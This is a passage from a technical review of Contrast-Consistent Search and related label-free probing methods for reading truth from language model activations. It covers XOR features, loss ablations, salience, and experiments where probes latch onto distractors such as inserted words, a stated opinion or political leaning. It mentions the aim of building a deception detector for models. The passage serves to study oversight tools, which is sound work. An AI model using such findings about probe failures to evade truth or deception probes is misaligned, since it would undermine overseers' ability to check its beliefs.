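| "negative. Banana" | 0 | 1 |

The last column is, up to swapping 0 and 1, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the word and the answer. The XOR of two yes/no features is 1 if exactly one of them is present. A linear probe cannot compute it from the two features alone. If the activation contains one direction for the word, another for the answer, and no other relevant information, the probe's score before the sigmoid is a constant plus a contribution from the word and a contribution from the answer. The scores for the first and last rows then have the same total as the scores for the two middle rows, because each total contains every contribution once. But the probe needs positive scores in the first and last rows and negative scores in the middle two, which would make one total positive and the other negative.

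CCS can therefore learn the word only if the model already represents the XOR along a direction of its own. Mean subtraction will not remove such a direction, because the XOR has the same average in both groups: half of the texts ending in "positive" contain "Shed" and half contain "Banana", and the same is true of those ending in "negative".

Truth has this structure too. A film review's sentiment is the same in both texts of a pair, and the statement about it is true if the sentiment matches the answer. A probe for truth must therefore depend on a combination of the question and the answer. We can't fix CCS by removing every combination of this kind from the activations, because that would remove truth too. Truth differs in being obviously useful for a language model to represent, whereas it is hard to see why the model would need to represent whether exactly one of "Shed" and "positive"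 appears.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, nevertheless maintained that the model represented this XOR, and guessed that such combinations were common. Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to disprove it. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and simple statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, recorded the activations at the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80% of the data. One probe was trained to predict the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not", a combination with no apparent use. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% was perfect or almost perfect. Probes for every other XOR Marks tried did as well, including one defined by adding "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed" to the end of random text.

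Marks also centred the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS centres the "Yes" and "No" texts. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". CCS could pick up an irrelevant feature under these conditions.

One possible explanation is that a large network makes many combinations readable by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even randomly initialised networks make broad families of functions linearly readable. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe did no better than 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can get by computing the OR of the two features, since OR differs from XOR in one case out of four. So training seems to have made the XOR readable in this case.

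That doesn't mean that the model learned to compute the XOR for its own sake. If a and b are features with values 0 or 1, then

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab,

where ⊕ stands for XOR and ab is 1 when both features are present. A model that represents a, b and "both a and b" along separate directions therefore makes their XOR linearly readable as well. Several comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that XORs arise as by-products of other computations in roughly this way. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which a probe pieces the XOR together from many features that each correlate with it slightly, but remained unsure. For CCS, the cause matters less than the result, since the loss does not depend on whether the model uses the direction that a probe reads.

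Another comment on the post proves that making every XOR of n independent features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more features, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, n can be at most 24. This limit does little to protect CCS, because a competing feature needs only its XOR with the answer to be linearly readable.

The XOR directions seem to be weaker than the directions for the features themselves, which is a better reason for optimism. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements that begin with "Alice:". In that data, truth and the XOR of truth and "Bob" always have the same value. If both were equally strong in the activations, the probe would rely on them equally, and they would cancel out on statements that begin with "Bob:", leaving the probe at 50% accuracy. Marks found that a probe trained this way worked fine on those statements.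 All of these experiments used short, uniform texts, so XORs may be harder to read in longer and more varied ones.

The theorems show that the consistency loss cannot distinguish truth from other labellings that also satisfy it. They do not alone refute the original claim that few other features pass the test, because that claim was about features in a language model, not every possible function. But Marks's results suggest that a model can represent such labellings in a form that a linear probe can read, even when they serve no apparent purpose. Together, the theorems and these results make the original claim hard to defend.

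### Several accurate probes

CCS does not single out one probe, even among those that do well on questions with known answers. Roger fitted CCS probes over 20 rounds, constraining each new probe's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The probes used activations from UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. When Roger trained on all of these datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was smaller for UnifiedQA, where the first probe averaged 92% and the second 91%.

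Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick out the model's beliefs. Roger argued that the 20 directions make this harder, because combinations of good directions are often good too, and just deciding which of the 20 to include in a combination takes 20 bits.

One of the creators of CCS replied that these may not be 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different planes will separate them, and the corresponding probes will give nearly the same answers. This seems plausible, since two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same yes/no questions must agree on at least 83% of them. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, brought both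 CCS and supervised probes down to about 50% accuracy, which fits this reading. But the drop may be partly because linear probes tend to do badly whenever two groups have the same average, whatever the groups represent.

The 20 probes are therefore weaker evidence against CCS than the animal probe would be, because they all roughly track the correct answers and Roger did not show that they disagree systematically. They could still disagree on up to 17% of the questions, and they may well disagree more on the questions CCS was meant for, where nobody knows the answer and the loss gives no reason to prefer one probe to another.

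In practice, training seems to favour some directions over others. When Roger ran ordinary CCS ten times from different random starting weights, it found broadly similar directions each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate. Since the loss allows many other directions, the similarity must come largely from how the features are arranged in the activations and how the optimiser searches them.

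## What determines which solution a probe finds

Two probes can have the same loss and give different answers, so the loss alone can't explain which one CCS tends to return. This seems to depend mostly on salience, which researchers usually measure by the variance of the activations along a feature's direction. The rest of the set-up (normalisation, prompt, layer, token and choice of pairs) matters largely because it changes which feature has the most variance.

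### What each half of the loss does

Schouten and Bloem trained probes with one of the two loss terms removed, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS had worked well. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Without consistency loss | Without confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
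| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the confidence loss lowered performance by 26 to 35 points, while removing the consistency loss lowered it by at most six, even though consistency was supposed to single out truth.

The confidence loss was originally meant to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5. A linear probe without a constant term does this if its weights are zero, or if they point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of the weight vector and discarding directions without variation. Probes trained on consistency alone still averaged only 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do something else as well.

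Consistency loss alone can be low for a direction that carries almost no signal. Suppose both texts in a pair have a projection of 0.01 along some direction. They are on the same side of zero, so the direction fails to separate them, but both probabilities are 0.5025 and the consistency loss is just 0.000025. A direction that separates the pair well, with projections of 2 and −1.8, gives probabilities of 0.881 and 0.142 and a consistency loss of about 0.0005, which is twenty times higher. The confidence loss reverses this ranking. Its symmetric version is 0.25 for the first direction and 0.014 for the second.

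A probe is confident when its projections are far from zero. If its weight vector has a fixed length, the vector must point in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this against the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance. On IMDb, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, compared with a typical value of about 0.016 for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Probes trained on consistency alone were nearly perpendicular to the leading components, and probes trained with full CCS were in between.

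Although the confidence loss contains nothing about truth, it can work alone on these datasets because truth is already one of the highest-variance directions after mean subtraction. Schouten and Bloem ran the ablation only where CCS had succeeded, so it provides little evidence about datasets where truth is less prominent.

### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem concluded that CCS should look for consistency relative to the variance along a direction. For a direction v of length one, write

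aᵢ = v·h̃(xᵢ⁺) and bᵢ = v·h̃(xᵢ⁻)

for the projections of the two texts in pair i. If v tracks a feature that flips within each pair, aᵢ and bᵢ are opposite and their sum is near zero. To avoid rewarding directions where everything is near zero, we can compare the size of the sums with the size of the projections themselves:

Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2 Σ aᵢbᵢ.

This is most negative when the projections are large and opposite, so the quantity to maximise is −2 Σ aᵢbᵢ. Starting from the differences aᵢ − bᵢ, which should be large for a feature that flips, leads to the same place:

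Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = −2 Σ aᵢbᵢ.

Finding the best v requires no gradient descent. Put the "Yes" activations in the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the "No" activations in the rows of X⁻. The score of v is then vᵀMv, where

M = −[(X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺].

An eigenvector v of M is a direction that M stretches without turning, so that Mv = μv, and the eigenvalue μ is that direction's score. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the highest-scoring direction, and each later one is the highest-scoring direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

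For the cat question, the centred activations were (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). With this one pair, M is diagonal, with entries 0, −2 and 8. The third number, which depended on truth, scores 8, while the second, which depended on subject matter and is the same in both texts, scores −2.

Schouten and Bloem also tried a ratio, Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), which is 0 if the projections are exactly opposite and 2 if they are identical. Both versions were almost exactly as accurate as CCS where CCS was reliable. Where CCS's accuracy depended on the random start, the accuracy of both versions generally fell between that of its worst and best runs.

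Neither version solves the selection problem. Under the difference version, a direction with exactly opposite projections scores Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), so among perfectly consistent directions, the one with the most variance still scores highest. The ratio ignores variance, so it may not distinguish between consistent directions at all. If there are so few pairs that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of them, then n pairs give n − 1 independent directions with exactly opposite projections, all with a perfect ratio of 0. Some preference for variance is useful when there are few pairs, because it excludes directions that fit by accident.

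### Sentiment in place of truth

The eigenvalues also show how many features flip within the pairs. If a dataset isolates one feature, the largest eigenvalue should be well above the rest, as it was for Amazon reviews. If several eigenvalues are similar in size (a flat spectrum), several directions are about equally good, and small changes in training could determine which one the probe finds. Schouten and Bloem found flatter spectra on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. The spectrum was particularly flat for the entailment dataset SNLI, where CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts.

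Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, a dataset in which each question gives a premise and asks which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. The two halves of each contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". CCS had a median accuracy of 55% and a best run of 68%, and classifying with the top eigenvector gave 53%.

To find out what the top eigenvector tracked, Schouten and Bloem read the questions whose two texts had the most extreme projections along it. Three of these questions are below.

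| Premise | Option with the high projection | Option with the low projection |
|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. (3.23) | His guests were gracious. (−2.25) |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. (3.06) | I lit a candle. (−2.18) |
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. (3.91) | She validated her theory. (−2.94) |

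The unpleasant option has the high projection both when it is the sensible answer, as with the smoke alarm, and when it is not, as with the dinner guests. When neither option is emotionally charged, as with a driver who pushes the gas pedal and either accelerates or sees a car door open, both projections are close to zero (0.04 and 0.33). The top direction therefore seems to track sentiment. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

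Sentiment is a natural feature of COPA, not one that researchers planted. It passes the consistency test because the two options often differ in how pleasant they are, so the sentiment of the chosen option changes with the choice. The model had information about the right answer, but the sentiment direction scored higher.

Reading the extreme examples required no labels, so it is a useful check when labels are missing. Labels were still needed to recognise that the second direction was better. Without them, a researcher would have known that the top direction looked like sentiment and that another strong candidate existed, but not whether that candidate represented truth.

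### How little the consistency loss adds

The original paper already contained evidence that CCS depends mostly on salience. Burns and colleagues also classified examples by the first principal component of the differences within pairs, much as Vicidomini later did. Principal component analysis (PCA) has no explicit consistency loss, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. One interpretation is that both methods owe their accuracy almost entirely to the contrast pairs, because once the texts in a pair differ mainly in truth, any standard method for finding the main direction of variation will find the one that separates true from false.

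On average, PCA achieves 98% of CCS's accuracy, but only about 95% of its improvement over the 50% accuracy of guessing. The difference varies by model. PCA was more accurate than CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%) and about three percentage points less accurate on T5 and UnifiedQA.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the individual predictions of CCS and PCA and found that, in every case tested, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. For example, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. The extra agreement fits the idea that both methods find the most prominent feature, but it is fairly weak evidence on its own, since any two decent classifiers will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

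The exact loss doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one based on each pair's midpoint and displacement. At one setting, their probes had weights very similar to those of CCS probes. At another, they were more accurate, though this result is tentative.

It would be wrong to conclude that consistency does nothing. PCA on the differences maximises

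Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) − 2 Σ aᵢbᵢ.

The first sum is large when the projections are far from zero, which the confidence loss also favors. The second part is large when they are opposite, which the consistency loss also favors. So PCA favors consistency too, but only weakly, and it can select a feature with enough variance even if the feature's values in the two texts are unrelated.

This seems to have happened when Schouten and Bloem used activations at the full stop after the answer. On the cities dataset, PCA's accuracy fell from 99% at the answer token to 51% at the full stop, while CCS still had a median of 98%. On Amazon reviews, PCA fell from 94% to 53% and CCS stayed at 93%. Truth was still easy to read at the full stop, since the second principal component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon, but the first component captured something with more variance, which CCS avoided.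 The ablation accuracies for full CCS match those at the answer token, so the ablation was probably run there. Truth was usually the first component at that token, so the ablation probably understates what consistency can contribute elsewhere.

### How the set-up changes what is salient

Mean subtraction is the clearest case of a researcher changing which feature is most salient. It removes the answer word as the main difference within each pair, but it also weakens the truth feature if the answers are unbalanced. Suppose a true text and its false partner always differ by g along the truth direction, and "Yes" is correct for a fraction r of the questions. The "Yes" text minus the "No" text is then +g when "Yes" is correct and −g when "No" is correct, so the variance of this difference across questions is 4r(1 − r)g². The variance is g² for balanced answers, 0.64g² at 20/80, 0.36g² at 10/90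 and 0.04g² at 1/99. A competing feature that remains balanced keeps all of its variance and may become more salient than truth. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the loss of performance became considerable at 20/80 on IMDb and at 10/90 on the entailment dataset RTE.

Burns and colleagues point out that rescaling activations can change the variance along a direction without changing the network's behavior. If we halve one direction of the activations and double the weights that read it in the next layer, the model's outputs stay the same but the variance along that direction falls to a quarter. Burns and colleagues divided all the numbers in a group by a common factor, which doesn't change the ranking of directions. Farquhar and colleagues divided each number by its own standard deviation, which can change the ranking. Burns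 and colleagues also searched for directions along which the differences form two tight clusters, a criterion that doesn't depend on scale, and this method averaged 70.2% accuracy. But sentiment can form two clusters as well as truth can, so a scale-free measure of salience still doesn't identify which feature a probe has found.

The token can matter as much as the scaling. On the comparisons dataset, truth was the first principal component of the differences at the answer token but the fourth at the full stop. The effect of the layer seems to vary by model. Burns and colleagues got better CCS results from the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than from the last layer. Farquhar and colleagues found that the layer made little difference to their results for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

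Prompt wording changes the model's activations before the probe is applied, and even an instruction to read questions literally can change the probe's accuracy. Using many templates does not reliably help, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no major difference between one template and several. Specifying the desired feature in the prompt is not enough either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements with two uncorrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning, and specified in the prompt which to use. Most methods, including CCS and PCA, did well when the prompt specified political leaning and badly when it specified correctness. With comments from news sites, they similarly tended to find toxicity when the prompt specified another trait.

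Choosing better pairs may not solve the problem, because it can be impossible to vary truth alone. Take the sentences "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". Each has a truth value, a polarity (whether it contains "not") and an underlying claim that is right or wrong. Any two of the four differ in exactly two of these features. For example, negating a sentence changes its truth and polarity, while changing the country changes its truth and underlying claim. Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenproblem to all six pairings at once and found three directions, one for each feature. This works well when a researcher knows which features to vary, but in COPA nobody had thought of sentiment beforehand.

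The random start matters most when these choices leave several features with similar scores, because gradient descent improves the probe step by step from its starting weights and may settle on whichever good direction is nearby. EleutherAI, which has worked on extending CCS, reports that the method's effectiveness varies so much between runs, datasets and models that it may take many trials to get a good probe. Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten, which hides this variation, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs. Solving an eigenproblem instead removes the randomness but can still return the wrong feature, as it does on COPA, where it returns sentiment every time.

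### When salience is enough

Defenders of CCS can reply that selecting the most salient feature is fine if that feature is truth. Burns and colleagues argued that it often is. Besides the PCA result, they found that CCS often worked well with very few contrast pairs, sometimes just one, though this varied widely between datasets. In a comment on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, one of the creators of CCS added that the surprisingly high accuracy of random probes is further evidence that truth can be salient. A model trained to predict text also plausibly represents truth prominently, since truth is useful for so many predictions.

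A preference for variance has another advantage, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrated for probes trained with labels. An ordinary least-squares probe gives each principal component a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. If the variance is tiny, even a chance correlation produces a huge weight. Adding a penalty λ on large weights changes the formula to

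weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples, so low-variance directions no longer dominate. Emneby and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another's. For the unpenalised probe, the error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. With the best penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for such interventions. The penalised probe was worse at decoding birth years but much better at finding something the model used.

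These results support avoiding directions with very little variance, but not choosing the direction with the most. Emneby and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the directions a network uses have high variance. Their labels also supply the covariance in the numerator, which is zero for a prominent feature unrelated to the target. A label-free probe has no such term to exclude features such as sentiment or political leaning.

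To rely on salience, a researcher would need to know that truth is more salient than every other feature that flips within the pairs, at the chosen layer and token, under the chosen scaling, and on the questions of interest. Truth is sometimes not the most salient feature even when the model's activations contain the answers. On a topic-classification dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression could recover the answers from T5's activations, while every label-free method performed at about chance. For another model, T5-FLAN-XXL, the most prominent direction on a version of this dataset did track the correct choice, but a direction almost as prominent separated texts about companies from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this ordering largely to luck.

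A researcher can check the ranking on questions with known answers, but it may not carry over to questions without them. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unrepresentative because they contain no feature more salient than truth. A researcher can use the eigenvalues to detect close competitors, but can't tell from a single large eigenvalue which feature it belongs to. Easy questions are especially unhelpful for distinguishing truth from what people generally believe, because the two nearly always coincide on them. A salient direction that classifies these questions correctly could represent either. Truth and popular belief differ on questions that people get wrong, which are the ones for which a label-free method would be most valuable.

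## Experiments in which probes find the wrong feature

If CCS returns the most salient feature that flips within its contrast pairs, adding a more salient one should change its answers. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant text into ordinary prompts and scoring each probe against both the correct answers and the inserted feature. Later tests used newer models and examined features that occur in real text.

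### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text; T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. For each model and prompt, they fitted CCS, PCA and k-means (which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters) with 50 random seeds per method. They used a probe with random weights as a floor and logistic regression on the correct labels as a ceiling. The ceiling may be somewhat too high because they measured it on the training data.

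With an ordinary prompt, three label-free methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) classified IMDb film reviews accurately on Chinchilla. When Farquhar and colleagues ended both texts in each pair with "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and PCA and k-means separated the two words. The CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy.

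Some probes still found the right answer despite the added word. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic, the first principal component for Chinchilla was still the correct choice and the second was the word. PCA and k-means therefore did well on the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the added word than the other two models, although some of its CCS probes found the word too.

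Farquhar and colleagues also tested the methods with another person's opinion, which is more plausible in a real dataset than random words. They told the model that Alice was an expert at judging reviews and that everyone copied her answers. After each review, they stated Alice's view, positive or negative at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods then predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so consistently across seeds. Stating Alice's view once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more repetition, and the main results for that model use five statements.

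Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation, which is that these probes may have detected whether two words match rather than what Alice believes. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" contains that verdict twice, while its partner contains one "positive" and one "negative". A probe that detects whether the two words match would output 1 for one text and 0 for the other, which is what the consistency loss rewards. Its output would always match Alice's opinion, even though it detected nothing about her beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can find the wrong feature, but it doesn't show that this feature is a character's belief.

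To remove this shortcut, Farquhar and colleagues conveyed Alice's opinion indirectly. The prompt gave three worked examples of topic classification in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, refused to choose "company" even when it was correct. They then tested the probe on a final question that contained no opinion from Alice. Half of the test questions were about companies and half about thirteen other topics. They used only the other topics to decide which end of each probe meant "true". Otherwise, they might have flipped a probe that tracked Alice's opinion on company questions and missed the effect.

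Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, but a plot of the leading principal components showed four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, so a prominent competing feature was present. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on both kinds of question, and Farquhar and colleagues did not try making Alice's views more emphatic. On T5-11B, the probes were right about 60% of the time on the other topics and much more often on companies, with or without the anti-capitalist examples, so they seem to have learned mainly to recognise companies.

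In the Chinchilla experiment, both texts in each pair end with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". Given the worked examples, when the text describes a company, the literally true sentence is the one in which Alice gives the wrong answer. A probe that follows Alice could therefore be tracking whether that sentence is true, though not the answer the researcher wanted. This would still be a failure for someone who wants to know the topic, but the possibility weakens the evidence that the probe ignores truth.

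### The choice of prompt

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without inserting an opinion or random word. One prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. Another began with instructions to read questions literally, research them carefully and avoid myths. The last attributed the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, accuracy was higher with both longer prompts than with the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

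Farquhar and colleagues argue that if a method detects knowledge, its results should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. This seems too strict, because the instruction may change what the model computes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes with labels and found that telling a model to assess correctness significantly changed the truth directions. It could also improve how well the probes transferred to other factual tasks. Probes trained with labels are therefore sensitive to prompts too, but with a label-free method, nobody can tell which prompt worked best without checking the answers.

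*Discussion*, a forum post about the same work, describes a failed attempt to find a competing belief. Farquhar and colleagues used a dataset of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show CCS recovering the beliefs of people with that stance, but got a mixture of inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of the group still gave the original hypothesis a 90–95% probability, and one member gave it 75%. They had originally wanted to build a deception detector by comparing what a model said with what CCS recovered. By the end, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for label-free consistency methods in general.

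### Sentences and their negations

Negation is a natural test for a truth probe because adding "not" to a clear factual sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They first trained probes on labeled true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. The probes were small neural networks with several hidden layers. For each of the model's layers and each test set, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.

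The table shows percentage accuracy on the science statements and on negated versions of some of them. The probes in the second and third columns of figures differ in their training data. One set was trained only on affirmative statements about other subjects, and the other on all the affirmative statements, including the science ones, plus 550 negated statements about companies.

| Layer | Science statements | Negated, after affirmative training only | Negated, after the larger training set |
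|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes trained only on affirmative sentences did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right on roughly 18% of them, because it would give the same answer as for the affirmative version. The actual scores fall between 18% and chance, which suggests that the probes partly tracked the truth of the claim being negated instead of the truth of the whole sentence. Results were similar for the negated company statements, where accuracy was 43–56% after training on affirmative sentences and 57–63% after training on the larger set, compared with 72–77% on the affirmative versions.

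Levinstein and Herrmann then trained CCS probes on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes had low losses, but their accuracies ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57% across training runs.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
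| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are far below the 0.20 of a constant probe. At layers 60 and 56, the probes reached these low losses by detecting negation, giving nearly every affirmative sentence a high probability and nearly every negated one a low probability. At layer 52, they detected some other feature that was no more useful.

Levinstein and Herrmann applied mean subtraction, which was supposed to prevent this. It probably failed in part because the probes in the table were not linear. They had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could separate two groups that have the same average but differ in other ways. The table is therefore weaker evidence against the linear version that Burns and colleagues used. But Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed near chance across various methods and settings, so the hidden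 layer may not be the whole explanation. The form of the pair probably matters too, since CCS did much better on simple statements in Schouten and Bloem's experiments, where the two texts differed in an answer token.

Later work suggests that the failure of supervised probes on negated sentences is less general than it first appeared. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false sentences like these almost perfectly. On negated sentences, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

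Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of two directions, one that reverses its meaning when a sentence contains "not" and a general one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. This suggests that the model computes whether the un-negated claim is true before it combines the result with "not".

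This explanation doesn't fit Levinstein and Herrmann's results directly, since they probed layers 52 to 60 of 60, well past the middle. They also used an older model and more varied statements. Another reply to their work, *Truth is universal*, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Probes seem to work on negated statements if researchers choose the layer and the training data well, but these successes rely on labels.

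Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of success on such tests would show that consistency picks out truth. Let P(x) be any property of a sentence x, such as "most people believe x". Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1,

because exactly one of the two must hold. A probe could give the affirmative sentence the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, give the negated sentence the remainder, and be perfectly consistent. The theorems that Farquhar and colleagues proved later are more general, but this version supplies rivals that a language model might plausibly represent.

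Some of these rivals are more of a threat than others. A probe that applied the rule "true and commonly believed" in the same way to both sentences of a pair would reject both whenever the true one was unpopular, and CCS would penalise it. To avoid the penalty, the probe would have to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently, which would make it a rather contrived function. The rule "most people believe it" doesn't have this problem, because people who accept a sentence usually reject its negation.

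Labels do not entirely remove this ambiguity. Levinstein and Herrmann note that researchers can label only sentences whose truth they can establish, so a supervised probe might learn "true and easily verified" or "accepted by scientists" and still score well on every available test.

### Stress tests on newer models

Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on datasets closer to the intended uses. Besides CCS and PCA, they included methods that prompt a model for answers instead of reading its activations. One of these is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which puts the model's earlier guesses into the prompt as examples and repeats the process several times. They also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled examples of an easy task (here, which of two numbers is larger) and then answers questions from a harder one. They used the base versions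 of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which are trained only to predict text.

Canavan and colleagues probed the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems and chose the sign of each label-free probe by its AUROC. Both steps use labels, so the scores are probably higher than a user without labels could expect.

#### Features added to maths problems

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each problem the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues attached a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. In the sycophancy condition, the prompt mentioned a professor who favoured that solution's answer. In the other conditions, they gave the solution extra punctuation or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

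| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| Different tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. That is plausible, though they did not measure salience separately. Another possibility is that the opinion changed the model's judgement. None of the methods let the model work through the problem in writing, so an 8-billion-parameter model may often have been unsure of the answer, and it is reasonable to defer to a professor when unsure. The professor was right only half the time in this dataset, but nothing in the prompt indicated that.

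#### Competing features in real text

On political statements from the LIAR dataset, most methods followed political leaning, whatever the prompt asked for. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may not contain the information needed to judge whether many of these statements are correct. That would explain poor accuracy, but not why the predictions matched political leaning better than correctness.

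The news comments came from the Civil Comments dataset, where sexual explicitness was the trait competing with toxicity. Among the label-free and easy-to-hard methods, only bootstrapped prompting favoured explicitness when prompted to. Easy-to-hard training failed here despite its labels, because the number comparisons included no comments that were toxic but not explicit, or explicit but not toxic.

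*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example, using a method without probes. Internal coherence maximisation searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The experimenters imagined a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and asked Llama 70B only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than random guessing, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt revealed the preference. The result still shows that coherent labels can differ from the ones a person wants.

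#### Unbalanced training sets

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% to test how much unbalanced answers undermine mean subtraction. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, but with only incorrect solutions they did about as well as with the balanced set, or better.

Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are. Subtracting the mean would remove the average effect of being wrong but leave this variation, which might still lie along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less, which would explain the difference between the two cases. Measuring the variance directly could test this.

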